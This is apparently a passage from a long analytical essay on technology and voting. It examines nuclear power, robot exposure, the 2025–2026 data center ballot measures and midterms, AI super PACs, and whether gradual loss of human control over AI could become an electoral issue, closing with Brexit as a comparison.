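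The researchers predicted what work a person of each age, sex, education and region would probably have done before robots spread. They combined this prediction with how easy each occupation was to automate and how fast the country was adopting robots. They couldn't rely on people's current jobs, because a welder who lost a factory job and now waits tables would seem safe from robots.

People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked. That is a large difference, since average support for these parties was about 5%. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent job and less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The effect on voting for the radical left was about a third as strong, according to Inkstick Media's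 *The Italian Job*.

The result held when Anelli and colleagues accounted for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, fear of losing status, and globalization. But no one assigned robots at random, and the exposure measure is built partly from education and other personal traits. If less educated men moved to the radical right for some other reason, and did so most in the countries that were adopting robots fastest, the measure would pick that up too. Still, two studies with different designs, on different continents, had results in the same direction, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be an accident.

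Voters affected by robots may have known that they were. In a 2014 survey of unemployed Americans that Frey and colleagues cite, 35% said that technology replacing jobs was a reason they weren't working, and 32% mentioned jobs going overseas. But no major candidate was offering to do anything about technology. Candidates did talk about free trade and immigration, which American workers are more likely to oppose if their jobs are easier to automate.

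Telling people that automation threatens jobs doesn't seem to redirect their anger away from trade and immigration. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave people evidence that automation was a bigger threat to jobs than either. Their views on both stayed the same.

AI could extend this pattern to people whose jobs robots mostly did not affect. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* notes that earlier research treated more educated people as winners from new technology and found that they tended to support mainstream parties. If AI threatens their jobs, some may also turn against those parties, though not necessarily over AI.

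### Comparing the cases

In the table, "party difference" means that voters could choose a party with a clearly different position on the technology itself.

| Case | Visible harm | Local cost | Party difference | Type of vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1976 | No major accident | Near plants, along with jobs | Yes | National election | Government lost, with nuclear power one of three main issues |
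| Austria, 1978 | No major accident | Near one plant | Yes | Ballot measure | Plant rejected by 0.9 points |
| Austria, 1979 | Accident abroad | None after the ban | Little after the ban | National election | Governing party gained slightly |
| Baden-Württemberg, 2011 | Accident abroad | Near four reactors | Yes | State election | Government lost, with the size of the effect unclear |
| Nuclear freeze, 1982 | None | None | Yes | Ballot measures | Passed in eight of nine states |
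| United States, 1984 | None | None | Yes | Presidential election | Opponent of the freeze won 49 states |
| Pirate Party, 2009 | Prison sentences | None | Yes, from one small party | European election | 7.1% |
| Pirate Party, 2010 | Less in the news | None | Yes, from one small party | National election | 0.65% |
| SOPA, 2012 | Websites shut for a day | None | No | None | Congress dropped the bill |
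| Ontario, 2011 | Turbines in view | Yes | Yes | Provincial election | Government lost 4 to 10 points near turbines |
| Robots, United States, 2016 | Lost jobs | In industrial areas | No | Presidential election | Trump gained more where robots spread |
| Robots, Western Europe, 1999–2015 | Lost jobs | In industrial areas | No | National elections | More exposed people favored the radical right |

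Voters acted on their opinion of a technology most readily when they could do so without changing the government. Austrians rejected Kreisky's nuclear plant but re-elected his party, and Americans approved the nuclear freeze but re-elected Reagan. Swedes gave the Pirate Party a seat in the European Parliament, but few voted for it when choosing a national government. The votes against data centers in 2026 resemble these cases.

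A clear difference between the parties seems to be necessary before people vote on a technology as such, but it isn't enough. Reagan and Mondale differed at least as clearly as the parties in Ontario did. Ontario's voters also had wind turbines near their homes that the government had put there. Swedes in 1976 had no accident to react to, but one party leader talked about little besides nuclear power in the last weeks of the campaign.

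The robot studies don't fit this explanation, because votes changed even though the parties didn't differ on robots. People reacted to what the technology had done to their lives and chose among the explanations politicians offered. A technology can therefore change who governs without leading to any policy on it. Trump's victory did nothing to slow the adoption of robots, and a voter who had lost a job to one might reasonably have thought the vote was about trade.

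With only twelve rows, many other explanations would fit the table just as well. The cases are also not a fair sample. Most are famous because something dramatic happened, and researchers are more likely to study elections where they expect to find an effect, and journals are more likely to publish those studies. Almost nobody has written about how voters responded to technologies that didn't change elections, such as cash machines, shipping containers and spreadsheets.

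This kind of selection can make a condition look far more powerful than it is. Suppose there had been 100 disputes over technology, and the parties took clearly different sides in 20. Suppose 5 of those 20 moved votes, as did 1 of the other 80. Someone who studied only the six disputes that moved votes would find a party difference in five of them and might conclude that such a difference usually makes a technology matter in elections. But 15 of the 20 disputes with a party difference would not have moved votes. To find the real rate for earlier technologies, researchers would have to list the disputes first and then look up the election results.

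## Data centers and AI in the elections of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, two Democrats won seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission, each with more than 60% of the vote. No Democrat had won a statewide election for a state office in Georgia since 2006. The commission sets rates for Georgia Power, the state's largest electric company, and had approved a series of increases while data centers multiplied around Atlanta. The election was unusually close to a single-issue vote because commissioners deal with little besides utilities, so voters didn't have to weigh their electricity bills against abortion or immigration.

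That makes the result unusually good evidence that electricity bills can change how people vote, but other factors also helped the Democrats. Few people vote in odd-numbered years, and Atlanta, a heavily Democratic city, was electing a mayor the same day. The ballot also showed the candidates' parties, and Democrats did well almost everywhere that November.

Virginia and New Jersey elected governors that day. Before the vote, Fortune (2025) listed the issues in both states, including tax breaks for data centers, their use of electricity and water, and how few local jobs they bring. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and its Democratic candidate, Abigail Spanberger, wanted technology companies to pay a "fair share". Stevenson and Behr (2025) reported in *With data center fights ‘tearing apart towns,’ Virginians cast ballots* that the banner at a rally against data centers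 in Manassas read "The Energy Bills Are Too Damn High". Spanberger won by about 15 points. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill, a Democrat who had promised to freeze electricity rates, won by about 14. A post-election article in Fortune (2025) suggested that the issue had resonated, but added that no exit poll had yet established whether people voted with data centers in mind.

It isn't clear that data centers caused the higher bills, though voters act on what they believe about the cause. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) compares states and finds that prices rose less where data centers grew more. Household prices rose by about the average in Virginia, which had the most data center growth, and rose most in California, which had little. But companies may choose states where power is cheap, which would produce the same pattern even if each new data center pushed prices up.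 New Jersey and Virginia also belong to the same regional power market, so a data center in one can raise bills in the other, an effect that a comparison between states would partly miss.

### The local votes of 3 November 2026

Voters sided against data centers in 40 of the 41 local contests that Bonatesta counted a year later. They approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have favored them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

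Most of the 27 measures were bans. Five covered all data centers, and twelve covered most of them or only the large ones. In Ohio the usual limit was 25 megawatts of power, roughly what 20,000 American homes use. Nine Ohio communities passed measures modeled on a proposed amendment to the state constitution that campaigners hope to put to a statewide vote in 2027, according to The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026). Other measures gave voters a say in future projects. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer will need voters' approval to build on a former General Motors site if the project costs more than $450 million.

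The 13 rejected measures included seven advisory questions and four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. Wilmington's council had rezoned about 546 acres for a data center in February, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted to overturn the rezonings.

Lundry, who ran a live tracker of the results, counted 47 measures that day, partly because the tracker included seven pauses on construction in Maine where Bonatesta counted three. It had the same single exception. The restrictive side's average share depended on what the measure did:

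| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size | 14 | 71% |
| Procedure that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Financial guarantee in return for tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

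Voters opposed data centers most heavily when a ballot measure addressed them directly. Procedural measures got less support. In Harwood, about 75% of 430 voters rejected a measure that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects. Rejecting extra requirements for industry isn't quite the same as welcoming data centers, though the VW Independent counts Harwood as having welcomed them. The other procedural measures averaged 57% support. The closest vote among them was in Sprigg Township, Ohio, where 53% voted to adopt zoning, the only way for the township to get a say over a planned data center.

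The restrictive side won in both Republican and Democratic places. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026), an academic study of local resistance, covers 42 ballot questions about data centers, on which support for restriction ranged from 60.1% to 88.3%, with a median of 77.2%. Of the 38 places that could be matched to 2024 presidential election results, 29 had voted for Trump. Restriction won 82.4% support in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris had received 64.7% of the two-party vote, and 79.7% in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump had received 77.0%. If the same people voted in Trenton both times, at least about three in four Trump supporters there voted to restrict data centers, since Harris's supporters could have accounted for at most 23 points of the 79.7%.

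Towns hold such votes where people are already upset, so these places weren't a random sample. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Some campaigns were unopposed. When Monterey Park, California, voted for a ban in June 2026, the developer had already withdrawn and the measure had no formal opposition, Governing reported. A well-funded campaign promising jobs and lower property taxes would probably have narrowed some of the margins. Still, the median result of 77% is close to the 76% who opposed a local data center in the national exit polls, so these towns may have been less unusual than expected.

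Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers within the city by two to one and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving one for Meta. Unlike an ordinary election, a recall doesn't require voters to choose an opponent with other policies. A Republican who wanted to punish a Republican senator for the same thing had to help elect a Democrat. Piqua shows that people will remove politicians over a data center when they can do it without compromising much on other issues.

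### Bills, water and land, or the risks of AI

Most of the opposition to data centers had little to do with AI. In the TrueDot.ai survey that OpenAI paid for, higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centers, at 23%. Harm from AI and strain on the power grid came next at 15% each, and 13% named water. In Texas, a University of Houston poll found that 76% of voters expected a new local data center to raise their electric bill.

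People gave similar reasons in their own words. In an August 2026 University of Massachusetts survey of a national sample of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed a data center in their community. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life, including noise, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026). *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) describes a national movement that had upset the plans of some of the world's richest companies. The people in such a movement may still have local complaints. Angela Huffman, a farmer who helped organize the campaign for a ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told the Ohio Capital Journal that she didn't oppose AI but objected to the loss of farmland and to an industry whose conduct felt "predatory" (reprinted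 in the VW Independent).

Opposition was also strongest close to home. When Stockton University polled New Jersey voters, they split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. If people had mainly feared AI itself, a data center's location should have mattered much less, because a model running in Nevada can replace a worker in New Jersey just as easily.

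About one voter in seven therefore had some objection to AI when asked about data centers. These voters probably included people worried about jobs, fake videos and children's use of chatbots, and probably few were thinking of a gradual loss of control. The votes did restrict AI in one way, since companies need somewhere to put their computers. But a company could satisfy voters who want lower electric bills by building its own power plant, which would not satisfy voters who fear AI.

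When the TrueDot survey asked voters what had affected their vote, 28% chose "politicians aren't listening", compared with 23% who chose the data centers themselves. The first answer isn't clearly about either bills or AI, and Lundry concludes that much of the anger was about who gets a say. Several companies had negotiated with local officials under nondisclosure agreements, and residents learned of a project only when it was nearly settled. They were trying to take back control of a decision that affected them, but from a company and a town council rather than from an AI system.

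### Whether data centers moved votes for candidates

Campaigns acted as if data centers would move votes. From January to early September 2026, they and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads that mentioned data centers in races for governor and Congress, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) cites a count by a group run by former Democratic staffers, which found that candidates or groups in 136 races had run ads about holding technology companies to account by election day. Many of the ads linked Republicans to data centers through tax cuts, donations or shares they owned.

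Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the same exit polls. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took the 56% in NBC News's poll to mean that data centers were a top issue for most voters. Heatmap News argued that data centers had probably changed few votes. The researchers in Massachusetts suggested that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to their defeat.

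Reason's interpretation is the hardest to defend. In the NBC poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor in their vote, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. The war in Iran and immigration enforcement also ranked well above AI and data centers. In the AP Voter Poll, a similar question covered only AI data centers, and about one in four voters called them crucial.

TrueDot tested how much such figures depend on wording by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only people who said yes got the follow-up question. In this half, 33% reported an influence. So about four in ten of the people who report an influence when the question assumes one wouldn't do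 so if they could first say there was none. Because the split was random, the difference is good evidence of the effect of wording. Even the 33% must include many Democrats who would have voted for a Democrat anyway.

Ohio's Senate race was the clearest contest over data centers. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat, ran an ad claiming that Senator Jon Husted had "force-fed" them to Ohio, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*. Husted had championed data centers as lieutenant governor. During the campaign he argued that they should be a local decision and proposed a federal law to make companies pay for their electricity. Brown had once applauded an Amazon data center, so opponents of data centers could criticize both candidates' records, but voters could still tell the two apart. In a poll that Trapnell (2026) cites in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 71% of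 Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

Brown won by about five points. In 2024 he had lost Ohio's other Senate seat by less than four points, so his margin improved by roughly nine. A national swing of that size would explain the whole improvement without data centers. Brown was also unusually popular for an Ohio Democrat before data centers became an issue. In 2024 his margin in the state was more than seven points better than Harris's. The best evidence that data centers hurt Husted is an August memo from the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns, which reportedly called them "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The committee had seen private polling, but it may also have been preparing an excuse, since the memo argued that campaigns can't repair a whole industry's reputation.

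In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centers. No Democrat had won the office since 1990. Heatmap News cites an estimate that her pause could affect up to 88 gigawatts of planned projects. Shares in data center companies fell sharply after the election, but investors were reacting to what she might do as governor, so the drop isn't evidence of why she won.

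In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by about 18 points two years earlier. The memorable nickname may not explain the upset, since Democrats were also winning in places without one.

Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, draws on another surprise, a Democratic win in southern New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. Such cases are hard to interpret because data centers had become so common. In June, Allen and Baustin (2026), in *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way*, counted more than 200 going up in dozens of competitive districts. If most close races take place near a planned data center, a party that wins most close races will win near many data centers, whether or not anyone votes on the issue. A fair comparison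 would also include surprises in districts without data centers and districts with data centers that didn't change hands.

### The Humans First comparison of counties

Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns on AI safety, tried to make a comparison of this kind. A week after the election, it gave journalists a memo covering 1,540 counties in 16 states (described in Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms*, 2026). For each state, the group measured how much further counties with large data centers had moved toward the Democrats than counties without them. It repeated this for "deep-red" counties, those that Trump had won by at least 20 points in 2024. *Voters Reject Data Centers At The Ballot Box* (Scott, 2026) gives further results.

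| Counties | Accounts for other differences | Extra shift toward Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| All counties with large data centers | No | 2.2 points |
| Deep-red counties with large data centers | No | 2.1 points |
| Deep-red counties with large data centers | Yes | 0.75 points |
| Deep-red counties with proposed data centers | Yes | 1.1 points |
| Nine deep-red host counties that the group's bus tour visited | Yes | 2.2 points |

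Humans First gains if Republican politicians believe that they lose votes over data centers. Its chairwoman, Amy Kremer, a founder of the Tea Party movement, led a "Data Center Revolt" bus tour in September. But the group reported the smaller numbers too, and it acknowledged that an association doesn't prove that data centers caused the shift.

The national swing to the Democrats complicates the comparison because voters don't swing equally everywhere and companies don't choose data center sites at random. If every county had moved by eight points, the two groups would show no difference in swing. Companies want cheap land near power lines, fiber-optic cables and often a large city, and many growing suburbs fit that description.

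Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Democrats gained 10 points in suburban counties and 6 points in all others, and that data centers had no effect. If 70% of the counties with data centers were suburban, those counties would shift toward the Democrats by an average of 8.8 points. If only 20% of the other counties were suburban, the others would shift by 6.8. The two-point difference would look like a backlash against Republicans over data centers, and it is close to the 2.2 points that Humans First found.

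The group's own figures suggest that nearly two-thirds of the gap in deep-red counties came from differences between the counties that had nothing to do with data centers. The gap fell from 2.1 points to 0.75 once the group accounted for past voting, recent trends, population, race and whether a county was rural or urban. The factors that Fox News lists don't include education, income or electricity prices, so differences like these could explain some or all of the remaining 0.75 points.

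The pattern held in 14 of the 16 states and in 25 of 27 races for governor and senator, but these counts overstate the strength of the evidence. Most of these states had both races on the ballot, and largely the same people voted in both. Suburbs may also differ from the countryside in much the same way in every state, so one mistake in the method could produce the same result many times.

The nine counties on the bus tour moved 2.2 points further toward the Democrats than similar counties. Humans First found no such gap between 2020 and 2024, which suggests that the nine weren't already drifting that way. But nine counties are a small sample, and organizers tend to send a bus where people are already angry, so the tour may have changed votes or only visited places where votes were changing anyway. If these counties are typical of places with organized opposition, the average for all host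 counties would understate the effect in such places.

In deep-red host counties, the number of Republican votes fell by 1.1% more than elsewhere, while the number of Democratic votes didn't change significantly. This is weak evidence that any Republicans who changed their vote were more likely to stay home than to switch parties. In a county with 15,000 Republican and 5,000 Democratic voters, the Republican margin would fall by about 0.4 points if 165 Republicans (1.1%) stayed home. If they voted for the Democrat instead, the margin would fall by about 1.7 points and the Democratic total would rise by 3.3%, which would have been easier to detect. County totals can't rule out switching, though, because some Republicans could have switched while some Democrats stayed home.

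Whatever caused the gap, it is too small to explain the statewide results. If half of Ohio's voters lived in host counties and data centers caused the entire 2.2-point gap, the statewide effect would be 1.1 points, and Brown won by five. But comparing counties misses any effect that is the same in all of them. Brown's ads ran across Ohio, and a voter 60 miles from the nearest data center could also blame Husted for a higher electric bill. The comparison could therefore show a small local effect even if the ads had worked well.

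### A better test

Counties are too large for this question. Some cover more than a thousand square miles, and most of their residents may never see the data center. A stronger study would use precincts, as Stokes did for wind turbines in Ontario, and compare those close to a data center with others in the same county:

Y_it = γ_i + δ_ct + Σ_r α_r D_irt + ε_it

Y_it is now the Republican share of the vote, and γ_i and ε_it mean the same as in Stokes's model. δ_ct covers whatever happened in county c in that election, including the local strength of a Democratic wave. D_irt is 1 if the precinct is in distance band r from a data center, such as 0 to 3 kilometers or 3 to 10, and α_r is the effect in that band. Precincts more than 20 kilometers away could serve as the comparison.

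If data centers moved votes, α_r should be largest in the nearest band, shrink with distance, and be close to zero in elections before the project was announced. A suburban swing would be an unlikely explanation if, for example, precincts within 3 kilometers moved 4 points further from the Republicans than distant precincts did, those from 3 to 10 kilometers moved 1 point further, and all of them had moved together in 2018 and 2022.

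Data centers often go up on the edge of town, where new housing is also bringing in new voters, so votes near a data center could change for reasons unrelated to it. To account for this, researchers could compare these areas with sites that a company chose and then lost for a reason unrelated to local politics, such as the utility being unable to supply enough power. The people who live near those sites should resemble the people who live near the data centers that went ahead.

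Another useful check is how votes shifted in counties where Democrats approved the data center. If voters there moved away from the Democrats, they were reacting to the data center. If they moved toward the Democrats, as voters elsewhere did, they were probably following the national trend. Voter files, which record who voted but not for whom, could help show whether registered Republicans stayed home.

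As of early December 2026, no academic study seems to have estimated how many votes data centers shifted in candidate races. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* studies when local resistance succeeds, and its election results concern the ballot measures. Precinct results take months to collect, so the first good estimates may not arrive until 2027. Even those estimates would measure only the effect of living near a data center. To learn whether ads about data centers shifted votes across a state, researchers would have to show the ads to a random group of voters before an election and compare that group with the rest.

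### The AI companies' money

The AI industry's campaign spending is a separate test, because the groups behind it disagreed about regulating AI rather than about where to build data centers. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

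Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Their biggest fight was over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Their combined spending was more than a quarter of all the AI money in the election. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

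Lasher, the winner, also supported AI regulation, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected it. Voters who cared only about that issue would have found him and Bores hard to tell apart, and the choice came down to other things, such as the support Lasher had from Jerry Nadler, the district's retiring congressman. Some of Leading the Future's ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts in immigration enforcement, so people who turned against him because of those ads may have been voting on immigration rather than AI.

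Public First's candidate, Bores, lost even though the $15 million spent to support him was nearly twice the $8.1 million spent against him. Either side's spending may still have affected the result. Bores might have finished third without the $15 million or won without the $8.1 million, but one race isn't enough to tell.

In the general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Because the two networks wanted opposite things, the candidates' party seems a likelier explanation for these losses than their positions on AI.

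Counting wins is a poor way to judge a super PAC. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Suppose 19 of a super PAC's 20 candidates in safe seats win, along with one of its five in close races. It can advertise an 80% success rate even if its money changed nothing. Supporting likely winners still makes sense for a group that wants a friendly hearing in Congress, but their wins aren't evidence about voters.

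Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future achieved its goal of keeping Bores out of Congress, but the district chose another supporter of AI safety. In October, before the results were known, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Both networks may be trying to influence politicians as much as voters. A state legislator considering an AI safety bill now knows that it could attract $8 million in hostile ads in a later race for Congress, and that $15 million in friendly ads might follow. If Leading the Future had been the only network, its spending against Bores could have discouraged such bills even without changing any votes.

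### Politicians who changed position before the vote

Some politicians adjusted their positions on data centers before the election because the issue might lose them votes. Abbott, who had courted technology companies for years, endorsed an "audit" of data center development late in the campaign, according to Brookings. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had generally supported data centers. After his Republican opponent criticized him for being too favorable to technology companies, he signed an executive order with new rules for approving data centers.

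Candidates in other states also turned against data centers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, endorsed a one-year moratorium on construction in August. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates in both parties hurrying to distance themselves from projects that their own leaders had courted. A Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026, cited by Brookings, found that they had gone from mostly positive about data centers to clearly negative. Republican candidates were more negative than Democrats, which suggests that Democrats were not the only ones who stood to gain from the issue.

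Arnold's theory would predict this, since politicians try to guess which votes an opponent could later use against them. They had good reason to worry in 2026, when a University of Pennsylvania survey found that opposition to new local data centers had risen by 12 percentage points between late winter and summer. Politicians could also have changed their minds because they learned something about power supplies or water, but that wouldn't explain why so many did so in the last months of a campaign.

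Such changes make the effect on votes harder to detect. Shapiro's order removed much of the difference that his opponent had been pointing out, and with it a reason for voters to switch candidates. If every candidate did the same, data centers would change no votes, even though fear of voters had changed the policy. Abbott still differed widely from Hinojosa after ordering his audit, because she wanted to stop approvals altogether, so Texans who cared about data centers still had a clear choice.

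Politicians can also easily promise an audit and then forget it. Shapiro's order is a better test of the voters' influence because he can weaken it now that the campaign is over. If he enforces it against a large project that state officials badly want, opponents of data centers will have made a gain that outlasts the campaign.

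## What would make gradual loss of control an issue on which people vote

Eight in ten Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but that opinion doesn't by itself affect anyone's vote. For gradual loss of control to become a voting issue, people would have to notice it, care about it enough for it to compete with prices and health care, and see that candidates differ on how to address it. At the end of 2026, probably only a small minority of voters met even one of these conditions.

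### Noticing the loss

In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that in five, ten or twenty years people will have "no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. Someone in that world might have a growing pension and safe streets, and so no reason to ask whether anyone could still change how these systems work.

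Voters can look up the inflation rate every month, but they have no familiar measure of human control, and Kulveit and colleagues left developing one to future research. Governments could start by publishing how many benefit claims or parole cases AI systems decide, and how often officials overrule those decisions.

Figures meant to show loss of control would need careful design. Suppose a state's officials overrule 12% of an AI system's recommendations in 2027 and 0.5% in 2031. The system may have improved, or the officials may have stopped checking. To find out which, an inspector could secretly add wrong recommendations and count how many the officials catch. If they caught 80% in 2027 and 15% in 2031, an opposition candidate would have evidence that people were losing control, even if no resident had complained.

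### Giving it weight

In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But respondents didn't have to give up anything to agree, and people can consider a problem a global priority without letting it affect their vote.

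Campaigners could try to give the issue more weight with voters by telling people more about the danger. Some critics worry that stories about human extinction distract the public from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

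The stories about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the stories rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of significance after correcting for the large number of tests. The larger third experiment showed no such drop. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

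Campaigners therefore seem able to warn about future harms without drawing attention away from present ones. Gradual loss of control would consist partly of familiar harms, such as lost jobs, that add up to something worse, so a message about it could start with a harm the voter already believes in.

These experiments can't show whether such a message would change votes. People answered right after reading, so the effect may have faded within days. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about the importance of other issues and whether they would sign a petition, but their main results are about perceptions of risk. Nobody chose between candidates. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment, people chose between proposals for regulating AI. Their choices can show which rules they prefer, but not whether they would leave their party to get them. As of early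 December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which voters choose between candidates who differ on AI risk.

### Seeing candidates who differ

A public disagreement in November 2026 came close to giving voters a choice on this issue, but it was between AI companies rather than parties. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, the Axios journalist Madison Mills (2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought people would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had said that society would want to turn some "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that people should stay in charge in many other cases, even if they decided less well than AI would.

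Rival executives took the opposite side, at least in public. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. According to Castro, Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they were building. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

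These executives all say that people should stay in charge, and their companies all sell systems that do more and more work without people. A voter choosing between them would have little basis for deciding. If the parties copy the argument as it stands, both will promise human control without having to explain what they would forbid.

Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, writing software or designing a cancer drug. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose control largely through completed tasks. Each truck that drives itself and each program that AI writes makes companies and governments a little less dependent on people. Amodei's distinction sounds sensible, and most voters would probably accept it, but a president could keep a promise never to let AI govern while people still gradually lost control.

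Amodei's more specific suggestions would give candidates something to disagree about. He said companies might have to slow or stop automation if it threatened severe job losses, or if AI systems were building their successors without enough human supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model already wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. If one candidate proposed a legal minimum of human supervision over that work and another opposed it, arguing that it would help China, voters who cared about the issue would know whom to choose.

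### Brexit

A vague complaint about lost control became decisive in Britain's vote to leave the European Union (EU). The UK Independence Party (UKIP) was founded in 1993 solely to take Britain out of the EU, and had little success in its first decade. Ford and Goodwin (2017), in *A Nation Divided*, attribute its later rise largely to immigration, which gave people a visible reason to care who made Britain's laws.

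Britain's net migration, the number of people arriving minus the number leaving, rose from 48,000 in 1997 to 268,000 in 2004. That year eight Central and Eastern European countries joined the EU, and Tony Blair's government let their citizens come to work without the temporary limits that most other Western European governments imposed. The share of voters who named immigration among the most important issues rose from under 3% in early 1997 to about 30% in 2003 and over 40% in late 2007. Much of that increase came before the eight countries joined, so migration from those countries can't have caused all of it.

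EU membership then tied the two complaints together. Members had to admit one another's citizens, so a government that wanted to limit this migration first had to regain the power to do so. Before the 2010 election, David Cameron, the Conservative leader, made the problem obvious by promising to cut net migration to "the tens of thousands". As prime minister he couldn't keep the promise while Britain stayed in the EU.

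UKIP campaigned against both the EU and immigration. In 2013, under pressure from UKIP and from rebels in his own party, Prime Minister David Cameron promised a referendum on leaving the EU if he won a majority. UKIP went on to win the most votes in Britain's 2014 European Parliament election. In the 2015 national election it won 12.6% of the vote but almost no seats. The June 2016 referendum let people vote against the EU without choosing a UKIP government, and 52% voted to leave, about four times UKIP's share the year before.

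Estimates of how many people voted over lost control in the 2016 Brexit referendum depend on how the question was asked. Ashcroft's *How the United Kingdom voted on Thursday* (2016) surveyed 12,369 people on the day of the referendum and offered Leave voters four possible reasons for their vote. LSE's *Leavers have a better understanding of Remainers' motivations than vice versa* (2018) describes the British Election Study, an academic survey that let people answer in their own words just before the vote. Three other polls, one by YouGov and two by Survation, asked which issue mattered most in deciding how to vote. What UK Thinks reports their results in *Which issue was the most important to you* and *Which issue is the most important to you*.

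| Poll | Who answered | Control over laws and decisions | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashcroft | Leave voters | 49% | 33% |
| British Election Study | People intending to vote Leave | About 30% | About 30% |
| YouGov | Voters on both sides | 32% | 13% |
| Survation, two polls | Voters on both sides | 11% to 12% | 17% to 22% |

Ashcroft's answer about immigration also mentioned the chance to "regain control", so the two reasons overlap. YouGov described a balance between independence and cooperation, which a Remain supporter could also choose. Survation used the more abstract word "sovereignty". In *Why Britain voted to leave*, Clarke, Goodwin and Whiteley (2017) used data from more than 150,000 voters and concluded that immigration was key, along with the personal appeal of Boris Johnson and UKIP's leader, Nigel Farage. Goodwin and Milazzo also linked support for leaving to local increases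 in immigration.

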